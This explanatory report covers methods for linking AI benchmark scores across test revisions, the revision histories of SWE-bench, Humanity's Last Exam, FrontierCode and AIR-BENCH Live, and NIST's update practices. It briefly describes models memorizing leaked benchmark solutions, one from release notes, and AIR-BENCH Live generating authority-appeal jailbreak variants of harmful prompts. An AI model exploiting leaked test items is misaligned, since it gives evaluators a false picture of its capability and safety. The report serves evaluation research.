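The research organization Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It works out their relative difficulty from the scores of models tested on several of them, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

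If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is the benchmark's slope, a measure of how sharply it separates models close to its level. If every slope is 1, this has the same form as the Rasch model.

Slopes matter because a model can score differently on two benchmarks of the same difficulty. Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 to both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, so a method that ignored slopes would misjudge both models.

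Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to these two. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Two indexes built the same way may still not be comparable. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index of progress, using mostly internal benchmarks. According to an online reference page, *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the two sets of benchmarks to compare the indexes directly.

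METR places tasks on a common scale by how long they take people. Its formula resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of an AI system's time horizon as the system's ability and the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty. Evaluators can add a new task to this scale without anchor items if they know how long it takes a person.

In practice, METR often has to estimate how long a task takes humans. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 suite. In an analysis that March, METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. METR revised the suite again in November, adding much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times are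 estimates.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's estimated horizons fall in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a small difference in ability produces a large difference in the estimate. This may be one reason its estimates changed so much when METR revised its tasks.

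NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents statistical methods that help with replacing items. It tests 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that could have been in it. It estimates generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which can treat items as a sample from a larger population and estimate the difficulty of each one.

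When a test changes, benchmark accuracy does not carry over, because it measures performance on one set of items. Generalized accuracy can carry over, but only if the old and new items come from the same population, and METR's experience shows how easily that condition fails. Generalized accuracy is also less certain, because a different sample of items would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report* explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A lead on version 1 may therefore disappear on version 2 even if the evaluator chose the new items carefully.

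Asking question writers to match the difficulty of the old questions won't avoid the problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Keller and colleagues found that the difficulty question writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for AI models. Before relying on new questions, evaluators have to run them on models and estimate their difficulty from the answers.

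### When a link fails

Leaked anchor items make new models look better than they are. In the Rasch example, suppose the anchors had leaked into training data and become 0.3 easier, relative to the new items, for every model tested on version 2. The gap between anchors and new items would grow from 1.0 to 1.3. The evaluator, assuming the anchors hadn't changed, would overestimate the difficulty of the new items and place B at 1.4 instead of 1.1. If only a few anchors had leaked, they would stand out from the rest and the evaluator could drop them, but comparing anchors wouldn't reveal the leak if all of them had become easier by the same amount.

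One check for leaked test items is to calculate scores with and without the public ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at almost 12 hours with all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. For most other models, the difference was only 5–10%. A leak could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. METR traced the difference mainly to a few machine-learning optimization tasks, and the model also did well at this type of work elsewhere. With so few tasks, the check can give reason to suspect a leak but can't confirm one.

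Linking also works poorly when models score near the top of a test. Under the Rasch model, a model that answers everything correctly has no finite ability estimate, because a higher estimate always fits its answers better. METR's results became less certain as models approached this point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Evaluators therefore need to collect the results for a link before the old version saturates.

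Errors accumulate over a series of revisions. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, nine links have a combined standard error of 0.1 × √9, or 0.3, which is as large as the difference between models A and B. If every link is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the total error is 0.9. Leaks could easily cause errors in the same direction, because each generation of models may have seen more of the anchors than the last. An evaluator can avoid a long chain by linking each version directly to the first, but only while the original anchors remain secret and difficult enough.

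All these methods also assume that one number can describe a model's ability. That is roughly true if models that are better at one type of task are usually better at the others, but not when a new generation improves unevenly. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, while gains on some other tasks in the same update remained exponential. Anchors drawn only from automatically checked tasks could not measure a model's judgment.

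Some critics doubt that any AI scale has equal steps. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If so, linked scores can still show which of two models is better, but they are weaker evidence of how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

### Can a linked score carry a safety threshold?

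It's harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold than whether it is better than another model. Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards at an ability of 1.0 on version 1's scale, and model B is estimated at 1.1. If the link has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 16% chance that B is really below the threshold, even with no other error in its score. After nine links, the chance is 37%. B's lead over A is more certain, with about a 0.1% chance of being wrong after one link and 16% after nine.

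In METR's data, the trend is also more robust than the individual results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

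A developer can allow for this by adding safeguards early. Suppose it adds them unless it is 95% confident that a model's ability is below 1.0. Safeguards would then begin at a measured ability of 0.84 after one link and 0.51 after nine. This protects against underestimating a model's ability, but each revision makes the rule stricter for reasons unrelated to danger, and developers may resist it.

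Even a perfect link between old and new scores would carry over only the number. The threshold of 1.0 mattered because experts had judged that models at that level could do something dangerous, such as break into a weakly defended network. A later model could reach the same number with a different mix of skills, for example by being excellent at finding software flaws but poor at moving through a network. That may not matter much for a ranking, but for a decision on safeguards, the evaluator needs to know whether the model can carry out the dangerous activity.

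A test's own scores are unlikely to show that its threshold has drifted. *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time*, a study of school testing, recommends comparing the test with another whose standard has not moved. Studies of US states' high-stakes exams made this comparison with NAEP, whose results tended not to confirm the gains in state scores. AI evaluators could compare linked scores with expert reviews or with trials that measure how much a model helps people do a dangerous task.

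A linked score can therefore be used to rank models, track a trend and identify models that need closer examination. It should not be the only basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. After a major revision, experts should reset the threshold by judging what success on the new tasks means. They should also run the new test on models that were clearly above or below the old threshold and see how they score.

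That works best when some models get intermediate scores. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models had all-or-nothing results. Even if experts agreed that Sol was below a threshold and the Astra models were above it, they could not tell from those results which score between the two should mark the threshold.

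## What happened when AI benchmarks were revised?

Zero Energy is new, but some older benchmarks have gone through several versions. There are five main kinds of revision. A repair corrects or removes faulty items. Hardening keeps the type of task but makes the items or the scoring stricter. In a replacement, users move to a different benchmark. In continuous renewal, the maintainer keeps changing the items, and in retirement, evaluators stop relying on the scores. The best-documented revisions are to tests of coding and academic knowledge. Safety tests have far fewer documented revisions, partly because their developers rarely update them.

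### Repairing faulty items

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and then hidden automated tests check the result. OpenAI used the benchmark as one measure of autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, so scores that were too low could make a model look less risky than it was.

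OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why many scores were too low. In one task, a user reports that a setting has no effect. A fix passes the hidden test only if it displays the exact warning that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model never sees. OpenAI asked 93 software developers to look for such faults in 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if even one reported a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

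With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had fewer long tasks, which could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict. If the 500 tasks in the new set are typical of those that passed the filter, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the tasks that OpenAI removed.

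The new set officially replaced the original, and OpenAI and the SWE-bench team introduced a new harness at the same time. The choice of harness could affect scores more than the repair. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name in January 2025 with 3,000 questions. On 3 April, the organizers finalized the set at 2,500 questions (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*). They removed errors reported through a bug bounty program and questions that were easy to look up. To find the latter, they picked out questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then checked each by hand. They filled some of the gaps with reserve questions. Scores hardly changed, and the old leaderboard stayed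 online as "HLE-preview" so that readers could tell which version a score came from.

In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* could still be wrong. The exam's team partially replicated this finding, according to an encyclopedia entry on the exam.

The way the organizers chose questions may have contributed to the errors in the answer key. They considered a question only if leading models failed it, and a model also "fails" a question when its answer is right but the key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models fail all of these and 15% of the sound ones. About 19% of submissions then pass the filter, and 26% of those have a wrong key. The actual pass rate was also about 19% (13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions). Human reviewers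 then had to find the wrong keys among the questions that passed.

In February 2026 a group at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, published its own corrected version of HLE, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026). The group accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and kept the other 689 but marked them as uncertain because it could not establish whether they were sound. One faulty question was about a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the target accepts the proposals if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because of tiny differences in how chips do the arithmetic. The group changed it to exactly 100% because the question was about the theory.

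| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points, and no model overtook another. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer changed. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find suspicious answers, so the new answer key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. There is no sign that Alibaba favored its own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained slightly less than average.

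The coding benchmark SWE-Milestone shows a similar pattern. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that 25 of the benchmark's 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or file path which the instructions didn't give and a model couldn't infer. Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but left the overall ranking largely unchanged. However, Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Gema and colleagues, in which benchmark errors did affect the order of models.

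Faulty items are therefore a bigger problem for a fixed safety threshold than for a ranking. If the threshold were 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, none of the seven models would cross it on the original version, but two would on the corrected version.

### Making a test harder

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, appeared in September 2020. By 2024 the best models had passed 90%. A harder version, MMLU-Pro, appeared that June, with about 12,000 questions that require more reasoning and have more answer choices. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which tracks how reasoning benchmarks replace one another, now puts the best models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro. Models took about two years to reach about 90% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about four years on the original.

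Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made its FrontierCode benchmark harder in October 2026. The benchmark measures whether a model's code is good enough for a software project's maintainers to accept. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws tasks from more projects than version 1.1 and has stricter grading criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. Cognition published both versions' results side by side, so readers could see that scores were lower because the test was harder, not because the models were weaker.

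| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

The harder version separates the models much better. The gap between the best and worst of these six grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last.

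No single correction could convert the old scores into new ones, because the difficulty increased by different amounts for different models. In log-odds, the scale of the Rasch model, version 2.0 is about 0.4 harder for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.2 harder for SWE-2. Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, so the totals aren't enough to tell which change lowered SWE-2's score so much. Scoring the old answers under the new criteria, or the new answers under the old ones, would help separate the two effects.

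### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of announcements of new models. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. Some tests rejected correct solutions that used a different function name, and others checked for features missing from the instructions.

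The audit covered only the tasks that were hardest for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it means at least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the limit. OpenAI's developers had checked the same tasks in 2024 and missed the faults, perhaps because some of them are hard to see until a capable model writes a correct solution that fails the test.

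The tasks had also leaked. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

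These two faults made each other worse. When a test requires a name that the instructions leave out, a model trained on the original solution has an advantage over one that has only learned to program. Higher scores then partly reflect how much of the benchmark was in the training data.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks and showed fewer signs of leakage.

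The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, soon failed as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that pace, the earlier formula for a test's useful life gives less than 14 months for the best score to go from 10% to 90%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, made less than ten months earlier.

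If models failed every broken task, no score could go much above 70%. A score of 80.3% means the best model passed many of them. Some of the broken tests accepted incomplete solutions, and a model may also have memorized some details that the stricter tests required. Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so an evaluator can't assume that a flawed safety test errs on the side of caution.

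OpenAI competes with other companies on these leaderboards, so it has a stake in which ones people use, but it isn't the only critic of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

OpenAI asked experienced developers to write new tests from scratch to replace SWE-bench Pro, because the problem reports and tests in software projects were not written to evaluate AI models. It did not name another public benchmark as a replacement.

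OpenAI can't withdraw a benchmark that other people run. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified, with the label "Flawed". Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs only the 484 tasks that work on its systems and that it made major changes to its harness in February 2026. Scores under the same benchmark name may therefore come from different task sets and harnesses.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The maintainer would publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The second score is especially useful after a repair because readers can see how much of a model's result depends on doubtful items.

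### Tests that change continuously

LiveBench's maintainers renew it continuously instead of waiting for it to fail. This limits leakage, but the best models have still ended up almost tied.

After the dispute over its answers, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to feedback. IntuitionLabs' *Humanity's Last Exam* dates the launch to October 2025. The fixed set of 2,500 questions stayed in use. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, described the exam in *Nature* in January 2026. Evaluators can use the fixed set to compare models over time and the rolling one to get more reliable answers. But with HLE-Verified there are now three versions, and a score reported without its version could be off by 10 points.

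### How AIR-BENCH Live follows new laws

AIR-BENCH is a safety test that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The 2024 version sorted risks into 314 categories based on government and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) presents a successor that uses AI models to keep the categories and prompts up to date.

A program first searches 16 official sources, including the websites of the US Congress, the EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, extracts clauses from the documents and translates them into English. A keyword filter keeps clauses that mention a concrete harm, such as fraud or hate speech, and discards administrative ones. Another AI agent checks that each remaining clause describes something testable. The program then removes duplicates, and a person reviews what is left.

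Next, the system matches the clauses to risk categories, which form a tree with four levels. GPT-5.4-mini splits each clause into separate risks. An agent takes each risk down the tree until it finds a category that fits or proposes a new one. For example, it might go from "Societal Risks" to "Political Usage" and then to a specific way of discouraging people from voting. Because the agent sees only one branch at a time, it could propose a category that already exists elsewhere, so a second agent compares every proposal with the full list before a person reviews the result.

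In the last stage, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts for each category, each in the voice of a randomly chosen fictional person so that the wording varies. A larger model criticizes each prompt and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites it, a cycle that repeats once or twice. A human reviewer can pick the best five, or the system keeps the first five. The system also makes a second version of each prompt that appeals to authority, as a simple jailbreak attempt. Another model translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The operator can skip the human checks and let the system run unattended.

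In its first run, the system added 21 categories, for a total of 335. They came from 31 clauses in seven jurisdictions, mostly the United States and China, and include autonomous cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). This only partly addresses a weakness of fixed tests, because the system will still miss dangers that no government has written about. A person also has to make any larger changes to the tree's structure, and the system doesn't yet track company policies.

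Naphade tested 14 models with 2,680 prompts each. A refusal scored 1, an evasive or partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so their scores don't measure how the models themselves would respond. The other 12 models' averages ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

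Naphade ran the old and new versions on all 14 models, using the same grader and only English prompts. Scores on the new version were 0.06 lower on average, but the differences varied widely. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and dropped from fourth place to ninth, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Naphade writes that the largest drops were among the most compliant models, but Kimi K2 was one of the models most likely to refuse the old prompts. Perhaps it had learned to recognize their style, in which case the old test had overrated its safety.

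The 0.06 reflects both the better prompts and the 21 categories added in the new version. Comparing only the 314 shared categories would show how much the rewriting alone contributed.

Future scores will be comparable only if someone repeats this exercise after each update. The system rewrote all the old prompts, so the two versions share no items that could anchor a comparison, and Naphade doesn't describe a method for linking later versions. Keeping a few secret prompts unchanged in each category would provide a link with little extra work. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini could also make scores harder to compare, because it writes the prompts and grades the answers, so the items and the grader would change at the same time.

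### Who keeps safety tests up to date?

AIR-BENCH Live's automation matters because many developers of safety tests lack the time or money to update them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built tests covering topics such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

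The developers interviewed knew their tests were aging. Several mentioned leaked items and saturation, even though the interviewers had tried to focus on changes in what counts as harmful. The one developer who updated their tests believed that models absorb prompts as soon as anyone publishes them, so they estimated an expiration date for each new dataset.

The other developers lacked a reason or the means to update their benchmarks. One team had planned to maintain its benchmark, but after putting it online and presenting it at a conference, the team never learned whether anyone was using it. Another developer needed new data about mental health, which was hard to obtain. Experts had needed many training sessions and several rounds of review to agree on the original labels, because even psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm. An update would mean repeating much of this work.

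Companies had stronger reasons to pay to keep their private tests current, because those tests inform their decisions. The interviewees who worked in industry said that internal evaluations change constantly in response to user feedback, activity logs and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. But outsiders rarely see these evaluations, so they can't replace public tests as a way to compare companies.

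Five interviews can't show what share of safety tests go without updates. Li and colleagues recruited interviewees mainly through professional contacts and social media, and people may describe their own work too favorably. None of the five worked mainly on tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where governments and large developers pay for new tests. The interviews are more useful for explaining why an academic team might stop updating a test after publishing it. If lack of feedback is a common reason, telling developers who uses their tests could lead to more updates. Li and colleagues suggest that NIST or a similar body could collect this information.

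The larger review by Yu and colleagues is consistent with this. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they examined, 89% use a fixed dataset, so few are built to change continuously. Maintainers can still revise them by releasing a new fixed set, for example each year. Only 34% include a statement of the risks they leave out, so users often can't tell when a test is out of date. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the counts as approximate.

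Yu and colleagues recommend keeping each version of a test fixed, down to the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a computer's "random" choices), while continuing to revise the test in new versions. They also recommend updating tests with current data and asking affected communities whether the scenarios match harms they experience. They suggest letting outsiders submit new test cases, which the maintainer would check and add to a numbered version.

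Version numbers can also show how mature a safety test is. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons published the predecessor of its AILuminate safety benchmark as version 0.5, marking it as an early version.

### How long did each version last?

| Revision | Kind | When | Effect on scores | Old results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Hardening | June 2024, after almost 4 years | Best models now at about 91% on MMLU-Pro | MMLU saturated |
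| SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified | Repair | August 2024, after 10 months | GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2% | Superseded |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 3,000 to 2,500 questions | Repair | April 2025, after 10 weeks | Little change | Kept as "HLE-preview" |
| Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Rolling | Continuous renewal | October 2025, after 6 months | Depends on the update | Fixed version still in use |
| Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Verified | Repair by outsiders | February 2026, after 10 months | Up 8 to 12 points | Published beside the new ones |
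| SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro | Replacement | February 2026, after 18 months | Not comparable | Epoch AI still runs the old test |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Pro | Retirement | 2026, less than 10 months after its recommendation | None | Developers should treat them with care |
| FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0 | Hardening | October 2026 | Down 9 to 26 points | Published beside the new ones |
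| AIR-BENCH 2024 to AIR-BENCH Live | Continuous renewal | 2026, after about 2 years | Down 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Old prompts rerun with the same grader |

The intervals range from ten weeks to almost four years and don't follow a fixed schedule. People usually revised a benchmark after someone found errors or its scores stopped being informative. The quickest repair, to Humanity's Last Exam, followed a program that invited the public to look for mistakes. Faulty tasks stayed in SWE-bench Verified for 18 months, until slow progress prompted OpenAI to check it again.

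These intervals probably make revision look more common than it is. All nine cases involve prominent benchmarks or maintainers who publicized their changes. Tests that have not changed since publication have no revision record, and four of the five people Li and colleagues interviewed had built such tests.

Benchmarks could be repaired more often as checking them takes less human work. OpenAI needed 93 developers to screen SWE-bench in 2024. For SWE-bench Pro, AI agents could inspect the code, run the tests and study failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. The agents were more cautious than the engineers and missed some problems, especially tests that were too lenient. But a maintainer could run such a check whenever a stronger model came out, without waiting for scores to level off.

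## How does NIST update its standards and tests?

Most of those benchmark revisions began when someone noticed a fault or a plateau in scores. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has to plan further ahead because government agencies and companies base their own rules on its documents. Its update schedules vary. NIST makes small releases of its catalog of security safeguards between rare major revisions, and it aims to review each cryptography publication at least every five years. Its newer work on AI evaluation has no fixed schedule yet.

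### Small releases between major revisions

The catalog, SP 800-53, lists safeguards, called controls, that organizations choose from to protect their computer systems. Many controls have enhancements, optional additions that make them stricter or more specific. A separate publication, SP 800-53B, contains baselines, starting sets of controls for systems at different levels of risk.

NIST published Revision 4 of the catalog in April 2013. Revision 5, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), followed more than seven years later, in September, after two public drafts. NIST also made later updates easier by moving the baselines out of the catalog and into SP 800-53B. It can now add a control to the catalog without adding it to anyone's starting set.

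In 2023 NIST tried a much quicker kind of update. Release 5.1.1, which NIST (2023) called its first patch release, added one control and three enhancements to address recent weaknesses in the systems that manage who can log in and what they can open. The public had two weeks to comment, from 17 to 31 October, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. NIST published the release on 7 November, three weeks after comments opened.

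Release 5.2.0, which deals with the risks of software updates, followed in August 2025 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. NIST announced three new controls: a standard format for recording security events, a review of the causes when an update fails, and a requirement to design systems that can keep working during an attack. The catalog lists only the last as a new control and the other two as enhancements. NIST also introduced a system that lets people suggest changes at any time and respond to proposals during comment periods. Accepted suggestions go into the next major or minor release.

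The version numbers don't show how much NIST added. NIST called release 5.1.1 a patch and 5.2.0 a minor release, even though 5.1.1 contained four additions and 5.2.0 only three. Software developers would normally call both minor, since each added something new. NIST may have called 5.2.0 a minor release because it also revised an existing enhancement, while the other changes in 5.1.1 were edits and clarifications that didn't affect how anyone implemented a control.

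### What the right to defer buys and costs

Organizations that already used Revision 5 could put off the changes in Release 5.1.1 until Release 6.0.0. This was easy because, as NIST explained, the additions were not in any baseline and NIST does not require organizations to implement them. Release 5.2.0 did not change the baselines either.

This option lets NIST publish quickly. A two-week comment period gives few people time to find mistakes, but a mistake in an optional control does less harm than a mistake in one that thousands of organizations must adopt at once. NIST's announcement of Release 5.2.0 describes a similar trade-off for software patches. Releasing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but a less-tested patch is more likely to disrupt customers' work. When a control is optional, organizations that need protection immediately can adopt it, and the rest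 can wait to see how well it works.

Deferral leaves organizations exposed to the weakness for longer. If Release 6.0.0 follows Revision 5 after another seven years, it will arrive in 2027, and an organization that waits for it will have gone without the 2023 control for almost four years. Deferral also makes "we follow Revision 5" vaguer. Two organizations can both truthfully say this when only one has adopted the new control, so a customer comparing them needs to know the exact release and which optional parts each one uses.

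AI evaluators could use the same approach for new test items. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and its maintainer adds 20 on a newly discovered danger. The maintainer could report the new items separately and base the main score on only the original 200, so that it remains comparable with earlier scores. But if the new items are optional, the developers whose models would do worst on them have the most reason to skip them. A regulator relying on the main score would then miss the danger that prompted the update.

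### Reviewing cryptography every five years

NIST's cryptography publications specify the methods that federal agencies use to encrypt data and sign documents. Many organizations outside the government also rely on them voluntarily. NIST currently aims to review each publication at least every five years, or sooner if problems arise, according to its *Crypto Publication Review Project*.

A board within NIST starts a review of a publication by asking for public comments. NIST staff examine the publication and the comments, and the board then proposes a decision and explains its reasoning. After a second round of comments, NIST makes the final decision. It can reaffirm the publication, revise it or withdraw it, among other options. Because it can reaffirm a publication, a scheduled review does not force NIST to change one that still works.

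SP 800-102, a guide to establishing when someone signed a digital document, went through the whole process in less than eight months. On 15 November 2024, NIST asked for comments by 14 January 2025. On 10 April it proposed withdrawing the guide, with comments due by 12 May, and on 1 July it announced the withdrawal.

Other reviews took much longer, as dates from NIST's log of the project show.

| Publication | Comments requested | Final decision | Time taken | Outcome |
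|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-15, 800-25 and 800-32 | May 2021 | September 2021 | 4 months | Withdraw |
| SP 800-22, on testing random numbers | August 2021 | April 2022 | 8 months | Revise |
| FIPS 198-1, on authenticating messages | August 2021 | November 2022 | 15 months | Convert to another type of publication |
| SP 800-38D, on a method of encryption | August 2021 | March 2024 | 31 months | Revise |
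| FIPS 180-4, on hash functions | June 2022 | March 2023 | 9 months | Revise |
| SP 800-102, on the timing of signatures | November 2024 | July 2025 | 8 months | Withdraw |

These times cover only the decision. When NIST decides to revise a publication, it still has to write the new version and ask for comments on it.

NIST has also missed its five-year goal for some older publications. The log first lists SP 800-106 (2009) for review in January 2022 and SP 800-132 (2010) in January 2023. FIPS 180-4 (2015) went almost seven years without a review. The log begins in May 2021, so NIST was probably working through a backlog from before the project started. Even so, setting a review date doesn't guarantee a review unless there are staff to do it.

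NIST sometimes changes a document without changing the method it describes. In December 2022, it proposed an update to FIPS 197, which specifies the widely used encryption method AES. The update made no technical changes, so data encrypted under the old text would remain readable under the new one. Similarly, an AI test's manual could be rewritten without changing the items, harness or grader, and every old score would remain valid.

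### Phasing out an algorithm

Computers can keep using an algorithm after NIST withdraws the publication that specifies it, so NIST often announces an end date years ahead. SHA-1, one of the algorithms in FIPS 180-4, is a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that should change if anyone alters the file. Researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005. In 2017 another team produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code, so one could pass for the other. NIST had already restricted the algorithm's use in digital signatures. In December 2022 it announced that SHA-1 should be phased out by 31 December 2030, and on the same day it proposed revising FIPS 180-4.

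NIST can also end different uses of an algorithm at different times. In 2019 its guide to these transitions, SP 800-131A, deprecated the older encryption method Triple DES through 2023, meaning organizations could still use it but had to accept some risk. From 2024 they could no longer encrypt new data with it, but they could still decrypt old data so that they wouldn't lose access to existing records.

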